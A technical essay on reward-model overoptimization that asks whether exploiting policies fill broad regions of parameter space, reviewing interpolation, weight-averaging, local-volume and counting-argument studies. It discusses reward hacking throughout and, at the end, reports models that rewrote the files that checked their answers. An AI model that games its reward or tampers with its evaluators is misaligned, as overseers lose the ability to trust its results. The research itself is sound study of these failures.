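Reward curves describe outputs, so they can't show whether two runs ended in the same region of parameter space. Testing that requires working with the weights. An experimenter can test networks interpolated between two trained ones, average several networks into one, or estimate how far the weights can move before behavior changes. Much of this work concerns classifiers and reward models. The closest experiment on policies measured proxy reward but not gold reward.

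### Interpolation and barriers

Take two networks with the same architecture, one with weights θ₁ and the other with weights θ₂. Interpolation creates a series of networks on the straight line between them:

θ(α) = α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. The experimenter measures the loss of each network on the line and subtracts the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. The largest excess is the height of the barrier. If the ends have losses of 0.4 and 0.6 and the midpoint has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.4 high. Two networks with no barrier between them are linearly connected.

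A barrier is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Swapping the neurons changes the weights but not the behavior. But averaging the original and swapped weights cancels the input weights of 1 and −1, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x. Curved paths can also go around a barrier. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues note in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) that earlier experiments found that curved paths of steady loss generally connect trained networks, even when the loss isn't steady along the straight line between them.

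For two exploiting policies, the test would need to measure both proxy reward and gold reward along the path between them. The policies would share a region of exploitation only if proxy reward stayed high and gold reward stayed low along the whole path. If gold reward recovered in the middle, they would share just a region of high proxy reward.

### A hundred fine-tunings of one network

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary examples, and pairs of runs gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average.

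The next test used sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts. Accuracy in judging whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor ranged from 0 to 66 percent across runs. The variation was concentrated in one of six categories, where the second sentence reuses the words of the first in a different order. The runs were reasonably consistent on the other five.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in any of many equally attractive local minima. Juneja and colleagues tested this by interpolating between the same 100 models. The five best models on the word-reuse test were linearly connected to one another, and so were the five worst, but barriers separated the two groups. These barriers were in the loss on ordinary examples, where all the models had performed similarly.

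All the models were sorted into groups by convexity gap, a stricter measure than barrier height. The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any segment of the line between two models. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on that line is 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The barrier between the ends is zero, but the barrier between the two dips is 0.3, so the convexity gap is 0.3. Groups based on this gap predicted performance on the word-reuse test well. Two groups also appeared in a task about duplicate questions, and they again generalized differently. In a third task, on grammar, outlying models were extremely rare.

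Neuron order probably doesn't explain the barriers, because an algorithm for matching neurons across runs found the neurons already aligned. More training didn't remove the split between the two groups. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger group, but those near the center of either group moved further in.

Loss varied even within a group. Networks between two shortcut-using models had a lower loss on the word-reuse test than either trained model. Loss also rose slightly in the middle of planes through three models from one group, even though each pair was connected.

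Runs from one pretrained network can therefore end up in separate regions even if they differ only in their fine-tuning seed. The five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained differed from one another in the same two respects as these classifiers. Only some of the five overoptimized, possibly because they ended up in separate regions.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reexamined the same 100 BERT models with model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. It describes the split by behavior and the split by connectivity as essentially the same. Because it used the same models, it can't establish whether models trained from a different pretrained network would also fall into two groups.

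*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates real differences between runs from noise due to the choice of test examples. It reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of the base and large versions of BERT on a paraphrase task. The base model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only 0.21 after correction for this noise. For the large model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the base model's spread was therefore noise, while the large model's real variance was about 100 times the base model's. A swing from 0 to 66 percent is much too wide for this kind of noise to explain.

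### Averaging reward models

Reward models appear to be better connected than these classifiers. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small reward models from Google's PaLM family on Reddit summaries, using preference labels from a larger PaLM model. The runs shared a pretrained network but saw the data in different orders, and some also used different learning rates or started from different checkpoints. The team interpolated between the weights of pairs of models and tested the interpolated models on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from unfamiliar policies. Their accuracy was at least as high as the weighted average of the two original models' accuracies, with gains of less than one percentage point.

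The different treatment of the output layer may explain the contrast with BERT. Juneja and colleagues used output layers with random starting values, whereas Ramé and colleagues first trained the output layer on its own, which limits how much early fine-tuning disturbs the rest of the network. A few pairs could also miss a second region. If a fifth of runs fell into one, a random pair would straddle the two regions only 32 percent of the time. Averages of six and ten reward models also worked, though, and ten random runs would all avoid such a region only 11 percent of the time. (The team added models in order of accuracy, which may have kept unusual ones out of the smaller averages.)

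They then trained policies against the averaged reward models and scored the results with a separate, larger reward model, the control. The control reward rose and then collapsed, as a gold reward does. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse. After 3,500 steps, a policy trained on an average of six beat the starting policy 99.8 percent of the time, according to the large PaLM model. It also won 79.4 percent of the time against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. An average of ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak.

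At least with two reward models, averaging their weights did better than averaging their scores. A simplified model in the paper suggests why. It assumes that each run learns a given feature with probability p and that features don't interact. With many runs, averaging the scores makes the feature's influence proportional to p. Averaging the network weights makes it proportional to p², because the feature has to survive averaging in both the body of the network and the output layer. An error that one run in five learns would keep 20 percent of its influence when scores are averaged and 4 percent when weights are averaged. An error that every run learns would keep all of its influence either way, so the team warns that if every reward model favors long summaries, the average probably will too.

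The runs therefore seem to share a region of good accuracy, although equally accurate reward models can have different exploitable errors. Sharing this region also depends on starting from the same pretrained weights. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks trained from scratch are not linearly connected, even if they start from the same random weights, so reward models with different pretraining seeds probably couldn't be averaged this way.

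### Averaging policies

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the policies themselves. They trained 7-billion-parameter Gemma policies from one starting point against one reward model, changing only the order of the prompts, so this is a comparison of policy seeds. A KL penalty kept each policy near a running average of its own recent weights. This average moved during training, so the policy could gradually move further from its start.

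A run's update is its policy's final weights minus its starting weights. The updates from different runs were at nearly 90 degrees to each other, as two random directions in such a large space would be. In earlier supervised experiments, the angle was between 40 and 80 degrees. But the policies' updates were so small compared with the weights that the angle between the full sets of weights was close to zero. Whether the policies share a region therefore depends on whether the distance between them is compared with the size of the weights or with the distance each policy moved. They were close together by the first measure but far apart by the second, since two updates of length 1 at a right angle leave the policies 1.41 apart.

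This geometry makes a successful average less informative than it looks. The midpoint of the straight line between those two policies is only 0.71 from the start, and an average of five such policies is 0.45 from it. An average could be a good policy simply because it is closer to the starting point. In the experiments, straight-line averaging did reduce the KL divergence, and it raised the proxy reward less than the alternative the team preferred, spherical interpolation. That method follows an arc and keeps the distance from the start constant. For a right angle, the midpoint is

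θ = starting weights + 0.71 · (first update) + 0.71 · (second update)

The proxy reward was higher on the arc than at either end, and the divergence was slightly higher too. This is better evidence of a connected region, because the path doesn't go back toward the start. Averaging several checkpoints from a single run didn't improve results, which suggests the separate runs had learned different things.

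Ramé and colleagues also interpolated from merged policies back to the starting policy. Proxy reward fell proportionally less than divergence did, so the interpolated policies had higher reward at a given divergence than the policies produced during training.

They then repeated the whole procedure, using a policy partway along this line as the next start. Proxy reward at a given divergence improved in each of five iterations, though by less in the later ones. Side-by-side comparisons with two models from Mistral, where a positive score favors the Gemma policy, did not keep improving:

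| Iteration | Score against Mistral 7B v2 | Score against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The differences are too small to establish a decline. But at equal divergence, responses were longer in the third iteration than in the first, a familiar sign of exploitation. Merging may have strengthened a preference for length that the runs shared.

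This is close to an experiment on interpolation between overoptimized policies, but it lacks an essential measurement, the gold reward. The team used the largest reward model available as the proxy, which left no stronger one to supply a gold reward. They also merged only penalized runs. They stopped a run without a penalty after about 1,000 steps, when it had reached 200 nats, and they attribute its fast gains largely to reward hacking. The arcs therefore connect policies with high proxy reward, but it is unknown how many of those policies were past the peak in gold reward. Wolf and colleagues had a gold reward when they restarted training from weights between a policy's initial and final values, but that line joins a policy to its own start, not to a policy from another seed.

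Connected policies don't need to have been trained on the same reward. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed interpolating between policies trained on different rewards. In the *WARP* experiments, merging a policy trained with a length penalty and one trained without it gave a better balance of reward and divergence. If policies with different incentives can be connected, a connection between two exploiting policies would reveal little about the exploit, because it might only reflect their common starting point.

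*Model Soup for Better RLHF* views that common start differently, arguing that the KL penalty often traps policies in a narrow region of parameter space. But the penalty applies to outputs, so it limits movement in weights only where changing them alters the outputs.

### Estimating local volume

Interpolation tests a single line, so it doesn't measure breadth, which depends on every direction. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes a way to estimate the size of the region around a trained network, the anchor, in which behavior stays nearly the same. The region is defined by a limit on the average KL divergence from the anchor's outputs. It includes every point that a straight line from the anchor can reach without crossing that limit, so it leaves out similar networks that are connected to the anchor only by a curved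 path or are separated from it by a barrier.

The basic method adapts one from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019). Pick a random direction, move the weights that way until the divergence reaches the limit, and record the distance r. After repeating this for many directions in a network with N weights, calculate

volume = (volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions) · (average of r^N)

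The formula is correct on average but almost always gives an answer that is far too small, by millions of orders of magnitude in large networks. This happens because it raises the distance in each direction to the power of the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, a direction that allows twice the usual distance counts 2^1,000 (about 10^301) times as much. A few very flat directions can therefore make up nearly all of the volume, and a random sample will probably miss them.

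Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample the flatter directions more often and correct for the oversampling. They find these directions from the curvature of the divergence or, in large networks, from gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer already stores. Improvements are easy to check because a larger estimate is almost always better. The estimate can't be negative and is right on average, so the chance that it is at least ten times too large is at most 10 percent. In practice it is still a lower bound, and it may fall short by different amounts for different networks.

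For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability that a network drawn at random from its initial distribution is within 0.01 nats of the trained one is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The word "broad" is hard to interpret at this scale, because making a region of a 31-million-parameter network 1 percent wider in every direction would multiply its volume by about 10^134,000.

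Local volume shrank as language models trained, and it was smaller around networks that had overfit and generalized badly. Scherlis and Belrose see this as consistent with the volume hypothesis, which holds that training generalizes well mainly because simple, well-behaved functions take up more of parameter space and the optimizer tends to land in larger regions. They think the strongest version, in which training selects networks with probability exactly proportional to volume and fit, is probably false for real networks.

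It is unclear what the hypothesis predicts for exploiting policies. An exploit that depends on many peculiarities of a reward model might need finely tuned weights and so have a small volume, while endlessly repeating one word is a very simple behavior and might have a large volume. Volume may also shrink during reinforcement learning whether or not the policy is exploiting anything, in which case a smaller volume late in a run would not be a sign of exploitation. The reference distribution also matters, because training starts from pretrained weights, and the chance of hitting a policy from a random initialization is a poor guide to how easily training can reach it.

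### Why flatness depends on scale

A simpler measure is flatness, or how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that most definitions of flatness can give different values for networks that behave identically.

Their argument uses rectifier units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Suppose a network outputs w₂ · max(0, w₁x). With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, raising w₂ by 0.1 increases a positive output by 10 percent. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but raising w₂ by 0.1 doubles a positive output. The second network looks much sharper in that direction, and scaling w₁ up and w₂ down by a larger factor can make it arbitrarily sharp. Many language models use other units, but their attention layers allow a similar rescaling because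 they contain two sets of weights that affect the output only through their product.

Rescaling also changes volume. If a rectifier neuron has 100 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing ones by 10 stretches the surrounding region in 100 dimensions and shrinks it in 10. Its ordinary volume grows by a factor of 10^90 with no change in behavior. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) points out that rescaling doesn't affect the KL divergence between outputs. A limit on that divergence is therefore a sound definition of similar behavior, but the volume of parameter space within the limit still depends on the coordinates. Scherlis and Belrose found that some regions have infinite ordinary volume because certain weights don't affect the outputs on the test data. Measuring with the initialization distribution makes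 every volume finite, but two rescaled copies of a network can still get different values.

Flatness often accompanies good generalization in practice, but not reliably. In the BERT experiments, group membership predicted performance on the word-reuse test much better than sharpness did. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly. A finding that exploiting policies lie in flat regions would therefore be evidence of breadth only if it persisted under rescaling.

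### High-scoring responses that training may not reach

Interpolation and local volume start from policies that training has already found. A reward model may have other errors that ordinary training never encounters, and one way to look for them is to search directly for high-scoring text. Kwa and colleagues studied the extreme scores of reward models by adapting a discrete optimization method, which searches among options such as tokens instead of adjusting a policy's weights. The results were consistent with light-tailed errors, as were their random samples, but they warn that future reward sources could have heavier tails.

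A light tail doesn't rule out isolated errors. A few strange responses with moderately high scores would barely affect the shape of the distribution, but a policy that found them could still exploit them.

Finding them is harder than the divergence suggests. Suppose the starting policy produces some exploit once in 10^12 responses. A policy that produced it half the time would need a divergence of only about 13 nats, well within the range of ordinary reinforcement learning. But a run of 9,000 steps with 128 responses each, as in the *WARP* experiments, samples about 1.2 million responses. If the exploit stayed that rare, the run would have about a one-in-a-million chance of sampling it even once. Training could reach the second policy only if partial versions of the exploit also earned extra reward.

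So a reward model could have many exploitable errors even if nearly every policy seed found the same few. A direct search could reveal the rest, but it would produce responses rather than policies, so it would not show how much of parameter space produces those responses.

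## What regular curves imply about the breadth of exploiting regions

PPO is stochastic, so two runs that differ only in policy seed soon follow different paths through parameter space. Suppose their gold rewards still fall by about the same amount at about the same distance from the initial policy. One could then argue that exploiting policies must fill regions so broad that training reaches them every time, because noisy runs would miss isolated points.

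Every exploiting policy has neighbors in weight space that behave almost identically, because a network's output probabilities change continuously with its weights. We know this without experiment, and it holds even for a policy that only one run in a billion finds. The open question is how large these neighborhoods are. To conclude from matching curves that they are large, we would also have to show that nearly all runs behave like the few observed, and that regions training reaches easily are large.

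### How much a few matching runs show

Suppose that each run independently has the same unknown probability p of a different outcome, such as a collapse. The chance that n runs all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three runs, the cube root of 0.05 is 0.37, which gives a bound of 63 percent.

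| Runs, all with the same outcome | Upper bound on the chance of a different one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Getting the bound below 1 percent takes 299 runs. If a fifth of all runs went somewhere else, a sample of three would include none of them about half the time. This is a real possibility, since two of the four smallest policies that Huang and colleagues trained collapsed, although that result is compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere from 7 to 93 percent.

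A curve contains more information than a yes-or-no outcome, so even three runs provide a little evidence about ordinary variation. If gold reward at a given distance varies normally between runs, the true standard deviation could be up to 4.4 times the one measured from three runs, at the same 95 percent confidence. With ten runs, the factor is 1.6.

The runs also have to be independent with respect to the source of variation being bounded. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, but from only five pretrained networks. Even if all 25 had behaved alike, the upper bound on the chance of an unusual pretraining run would have been 45 percent, based on five independent runs, rather than the 11 percent that 25 would give.

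### A region can be easy to reach without being large

In a toy example, a network has a single weight that ranges from 0 to 10. The loss is low in two regions, from 8.9 to 9.0 and from 9.4 to 9.9, with a ridge between them at 9.2. Training moves the weight downhill. From a random starting value, the weight ends in the narrow region 92 percent of the time, although the other region is five times as wide. From a fixed start at 4, it always ends in the narrow region unless noise carries it over the ridge.

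Scherlis and Belrose make the same distinction in a footnote to their work on local volume, separating a region of low loss from a basin, which is the whole set of points that flow toward that region. They also suggest measuring the set of initial weights that lead to a given behavior after training. This measure of reachability would correspond almost exactly to the probability that training produces the behavior. It differs from the volume around the final network, which for their small Pythia model was so tiny that a random draw would never hit it, even though training did.

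In overoptimization experiments, runs with different policy seeds all start from the same checkpoint, so agreement between them is evidence about what training reaches from that checkpoint with the reward model used.

Reachability can also change while the parameter space stays the same. A comment on Belrose and Pope's 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game in which a coin always lay at the right edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. The set of weights that make an agent run right had the same volume before and after the change in the data, but training no longer led there.

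Ordinary training can even move steadily into smaller regions. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97, a task known for grokking, where accuracy on new examples jumps long after the network has fit its training data. Between 500 and 5,000 passes over the data, the training loss hardly changed, but the volume of the region around the network shrank substantially and test accuracy rose dramatically. Their volume estimates have the usual weaknesses, including that they tend to depend on the longest of 500 random directions.

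### Published arguments from volume

Most published arguments go the other way, inferring the chance that training finds a region from the region's volume. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* is probably the best-known example. The researchers trained a classifier to separate two intertwined spirals, and it reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new points. They then searched near the training path, using a modified loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. Close to every point they tried, they found networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data. In their words, "bad minima are everywhere", yet ordinary training avoids them.

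They explain this by the difference in volume between the regions around good and bad solutions. On a task with photographs of house numbers, they estimated that the regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

By analogy, a reward model could have exploits everywhere that training misses because they are small, and a run that does find one would be evidence that it is large. But the analogy fails because the objectives differ. The bad classifiers had the same training loss as the good one, so ordinary training did not favor either kind and volume could decide which it found. An exploiting policy earns more proxy reward than an honest one, so training favors it whatever its volume. The argument fits direct preference methods better, because Rafailov and colleagues showed that the losses these methods use can have infinitely many minima that differ only on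 responses outside the data.

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, makes the tradeoff between fit and volume more precise. As Scherlis and Belrose explain, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within c of a minimum shrinks roughly as c^k when c is small. A smaller k means a larger region and a simpler solution. With n training examples, settings within 1/n of the minimum fit the data about equally well, so Bayesian inference gives the region a weight of roughly

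exp(−n·L) · n^(−k)

where L is the average loss per example at the minimum. Take a simple solution whose loss is 0.01 higher than an accurate one's but whose k is lower by 50. With 10,000 examples, the poorer fit costs 100 nats and the simplicity gains 50·log(10,000), or 461, so the simple solution wins. With 100,000 examples, the cost is 1,000 and the gain 576, so it loses.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies this theory to alignment and warns that training may settle on simplistic and dangerous alternatives to complex human values. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" could be a mild example, and the calculation suggests that more data would correct it. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimization with more data, though almost any theory would predict that. The theory describes Bayesian inference on a fixed dataset. Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training matches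 this, and PPO does not train a policy on a fixed dataset.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the more sweeping claim that robustly safe policies have zero volume in parameter space, so training will almost surely miss them. Its proof sketch argues that because the boundary between safe and unsafe policies is a lower-dimensional surface, the safe set has no interior. That doesn't follow, because a circle has no area but the disc inside it does. Gradient descent can also converge to a set with zero volume. In three dimensions, for example, gradient descent on the loss x² + y² approaches the line x = y = 0 from every starting point. The same reasoning would imply that training almost surely misses policies that exploit a reward model, yet these appear repeatedly in experiments.

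Belrose and Pope criticize a related inference, that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against their developers because more possible systems would scheme than wouldn't. They show that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalize. There are 100 million possible four-digit addition problems, and one experiment trained a network on 992 of them. Nearly all functions that fit those 992 answers get the rest wrong, but the network generalized. Belrose and Pope think the mistake is treating every possibility as equally likely.

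Evan Hubinger and others replied in the comments that one should count weight settings instead of functions. A simple function leaves many weights free to vary, so more settings produce it, and a count of settings would correctly predict generalization. This preserves a version of the volume argument, but the answer then depends on how the network maps weights to behavior, which nobody has measured for exploiting policies.

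*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) offers another way to measure breadth, by comparing the dimensions of the surfaces formed by the weight settings that solve a training problem. These surfaces generally extend to infinity, so their volume means little. If a network with a million weights must produce one number for each of 1,000 examples, the surfaces have at least 999,000 dimensions. Hebbar expects training to reach a higher-dimensional surface from a larger part of parameter space, other things being equal. That would connect breadth to reachability, but other things are rarely equal in reinforcement learning from one checkpoint, since the start may lie much closer to one surface than to another.

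The dispute resumed in May 2026 with a forum post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, that drew on Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint inside the circle. "Random" has no meaning here until someone specifies the sampling process. One commenter, williawa, objected that almost any reasonable way of sampling would make friendly goals rare, so counting gives some evidence even if the details of training matter most. The original poster agreed that it gives some evidence, but offered a counterexample from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has repeatedly produced legs.

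Exploits may make up a negligible share of parameter space and still appear in every run, because the selection process favors them.

### Other explanations for matching curves

One possible explanation for regular curves, other than broad exploiting regions, is that output statistics fix the curve regardless of the weights, as they do in best-of-n. This can also hold for a policy with trained weights, if training is ideal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the ideal policy's gain in the reward it optimizes equals the strength of the KL penalty times the sum of the KL divergences between the starting and optimized policies in both directions. This identity doesn't involve the weights. If the starting policy's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is √2·σ·d, so two networks with nothing in common internally would have the same gain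 at each d if their responses' rewards had the same spread.

Gao and colleagues' policy-size experiment supports this account. Their 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies had nearly the same peak when optimized against the same reward model. Networks of different sizes don't share a parameter space, so no single region could have contained both. Each space could have had its own broad region, but a common reward model and similar responses would better explain why the peaks fell at nearly the same distance. The evidence is thin, though, and real PPO runs fall well short of the ideal policy, so output statistics can't be the whole explanation.

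Alternatively, many small, separate regions may produce the same score. Fan and colleagues use this idea to explain why training on the spiral task and in modular arithmetic sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than others that would have fit the same data. They suggest that the small solutions may be so numerous that together they take up more space. In a network with 1,000 weights, a region 1 percent wider in every direction has about 21,000 times the volume, so the narrower regions would have to be at least that many times more common. Nobody has counted such regions for a language model, and results in these experiments varied enough between seeds to make the comparison uncertain.

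The shared checkpoint may also explain most of the regularity, by putting every run close to the same exploits. This could be true even though the updates from different runs were almost at right angles in the policies that Ramé and colleagues trained. If each update is the sum of a shared part and an independent random part, two updates at 85 degrees to each other would still have a shared part about 30 percent as long as either update. That part could account for the entire change in behavior, with the rest being noise that hardly affects the outputs.

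If the published curve is an average, the individual runs may not match at all, because averaging can turn sudden collapses at different times into one gentle decline.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts for four kinds of comparison.

| Explanation | New policy seed | New reward-model seed | New pretrained start | Interpolation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exploiting region | Same curve | Repeatable for each reward model, but not necessarily the same | Same curve | Proxy reward stays high, gold reward stays low |
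| Output statistics | Same curve | Changes if the proxy's errors change | Same curve if the new start writes similar responses | No prediction |
| Many small regions | Same curve, perhaps from different exploits | No clear prediction | Similar curve | Proxy reward drops or gold reward recovers partway |
| Shared start | Same curve | Similar if the nearest exploits are shared errors | Curve may change | Usually no barrier, whatever the exploit |
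| Averaging | Same average, different individual curves | Wider spread between curves | Wider spread between curves | Barriers between some pairs |

All five explanations allow the average curve to repeat with a new policy seed. The low variance that Coste and colleagues found across three policy seeds is the most direct evidence of repeatability, but it is therefore almost no evidence for breadth over the other explanations. They concluded more modestly that their wider replication of the 2022 results "hints at the general nature of overoptimization".

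Changing the reward-model seed is more informative. This changed the shape of the curve in experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Khalaf and colleagues, although Khalaf and colleagues also varied the data. The starting policy was the same, so what training could exploit did not depend on that policy alone. An explanation based on output statistics predicts this, since a new reward model changes the relation between proxy and gold reward. The result is also compatible with broad exploiting regions if each reward model has its own, but that claim is much weaker than the claim that exploiting policies in general fill much of parameter space.

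The last two columns would best distinguish between the explanations, but they contain little data. Apart from the comparison of policy sizes, the curve experiments started from only one pretrained model in each setting, and the interpolations by Ramé and colleagues had no gold reward.

### Exploits that need no luck

The argument for breadth does show that training doesn't need a lucky run to exploit a flaw that the policy already triggers in every batch. Overoptimization has made policies worse in several model families, with and without a separate reward model.

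Even a behavior that a response either has or lacks, such as using a list, can be common enough to appear in almost every batch. If a policy uses lists in 8 percent of its responses at the start of training, the rate in the assistant data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, only one in 43,000 batches of 128 responses will contain no list. Almost every update can therefore compare responses with and without lists and shift probability toward whichever scores higher. As a result, two runs with different seeds get nearly the same reward signal while both policies are still close to where they started.

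This is good evidence against the view that exploits are so rare in parameter space that gradient training will usually miss them. Whether training finds exploits of this kind depends on how often the starting policy produces some version of the behavior and whether a little more of it earns a little more reward, not on how rare the exploits are in parameter space. A developer shouldn't expect a new seed to avoid the problem, although a new reward model might.

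### Why rare, extreme exploits are different

Two reward models could be identical except that the second gives an enormous score to one nonsense string. If the starting policy almost never produces that string, and partial versions of it earn nothing extra, the two reward models will give the same curves, with the same peak and coefficients, for as many seeds as it is practical to run.

A smooth curve can also hide a rare exploit that the policy has already learned. If one response in 10,000 contains the exploit, a test with one response to each of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. Even if each such response loses 10 points of gold reward, the true average falls by 0.001. And if the exploit appears in only one run in 50, there is a 94 percent chance that it won't appear in any of three runs.

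Belrose and Pope give a reason to expect that optimizing hard for a learned score will produce crude exploits rather than clever schemes. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that more selection would produce "adversarial examples to the classifier", such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the administrator, because the classifier has learned simple features that separate safe plans from risky ones. Overoptimized language models have similarly produced long or repetitive text.

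The argument depends on the evaluator being a classifier with simple learned features. When the evaluator is a program that the policy can edit, a more elaborate exploit can get the maximum score. Some of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained rewrote the files that checked their answers, and more did so after fine-tuning on data that included a small share of tampering examples.

The fine-tuning made the exploit easier to reach by changing where training started. A more capable policy might reach such an exploit without that fine-tuning if it could work out how the evaluator operates, because its first attempts could then include outputs that a weaker policy would never sample. An exploit that no seed found with an older starting policy could therefore appear in every run with a newer one, and the old curves would not have shown the risk.
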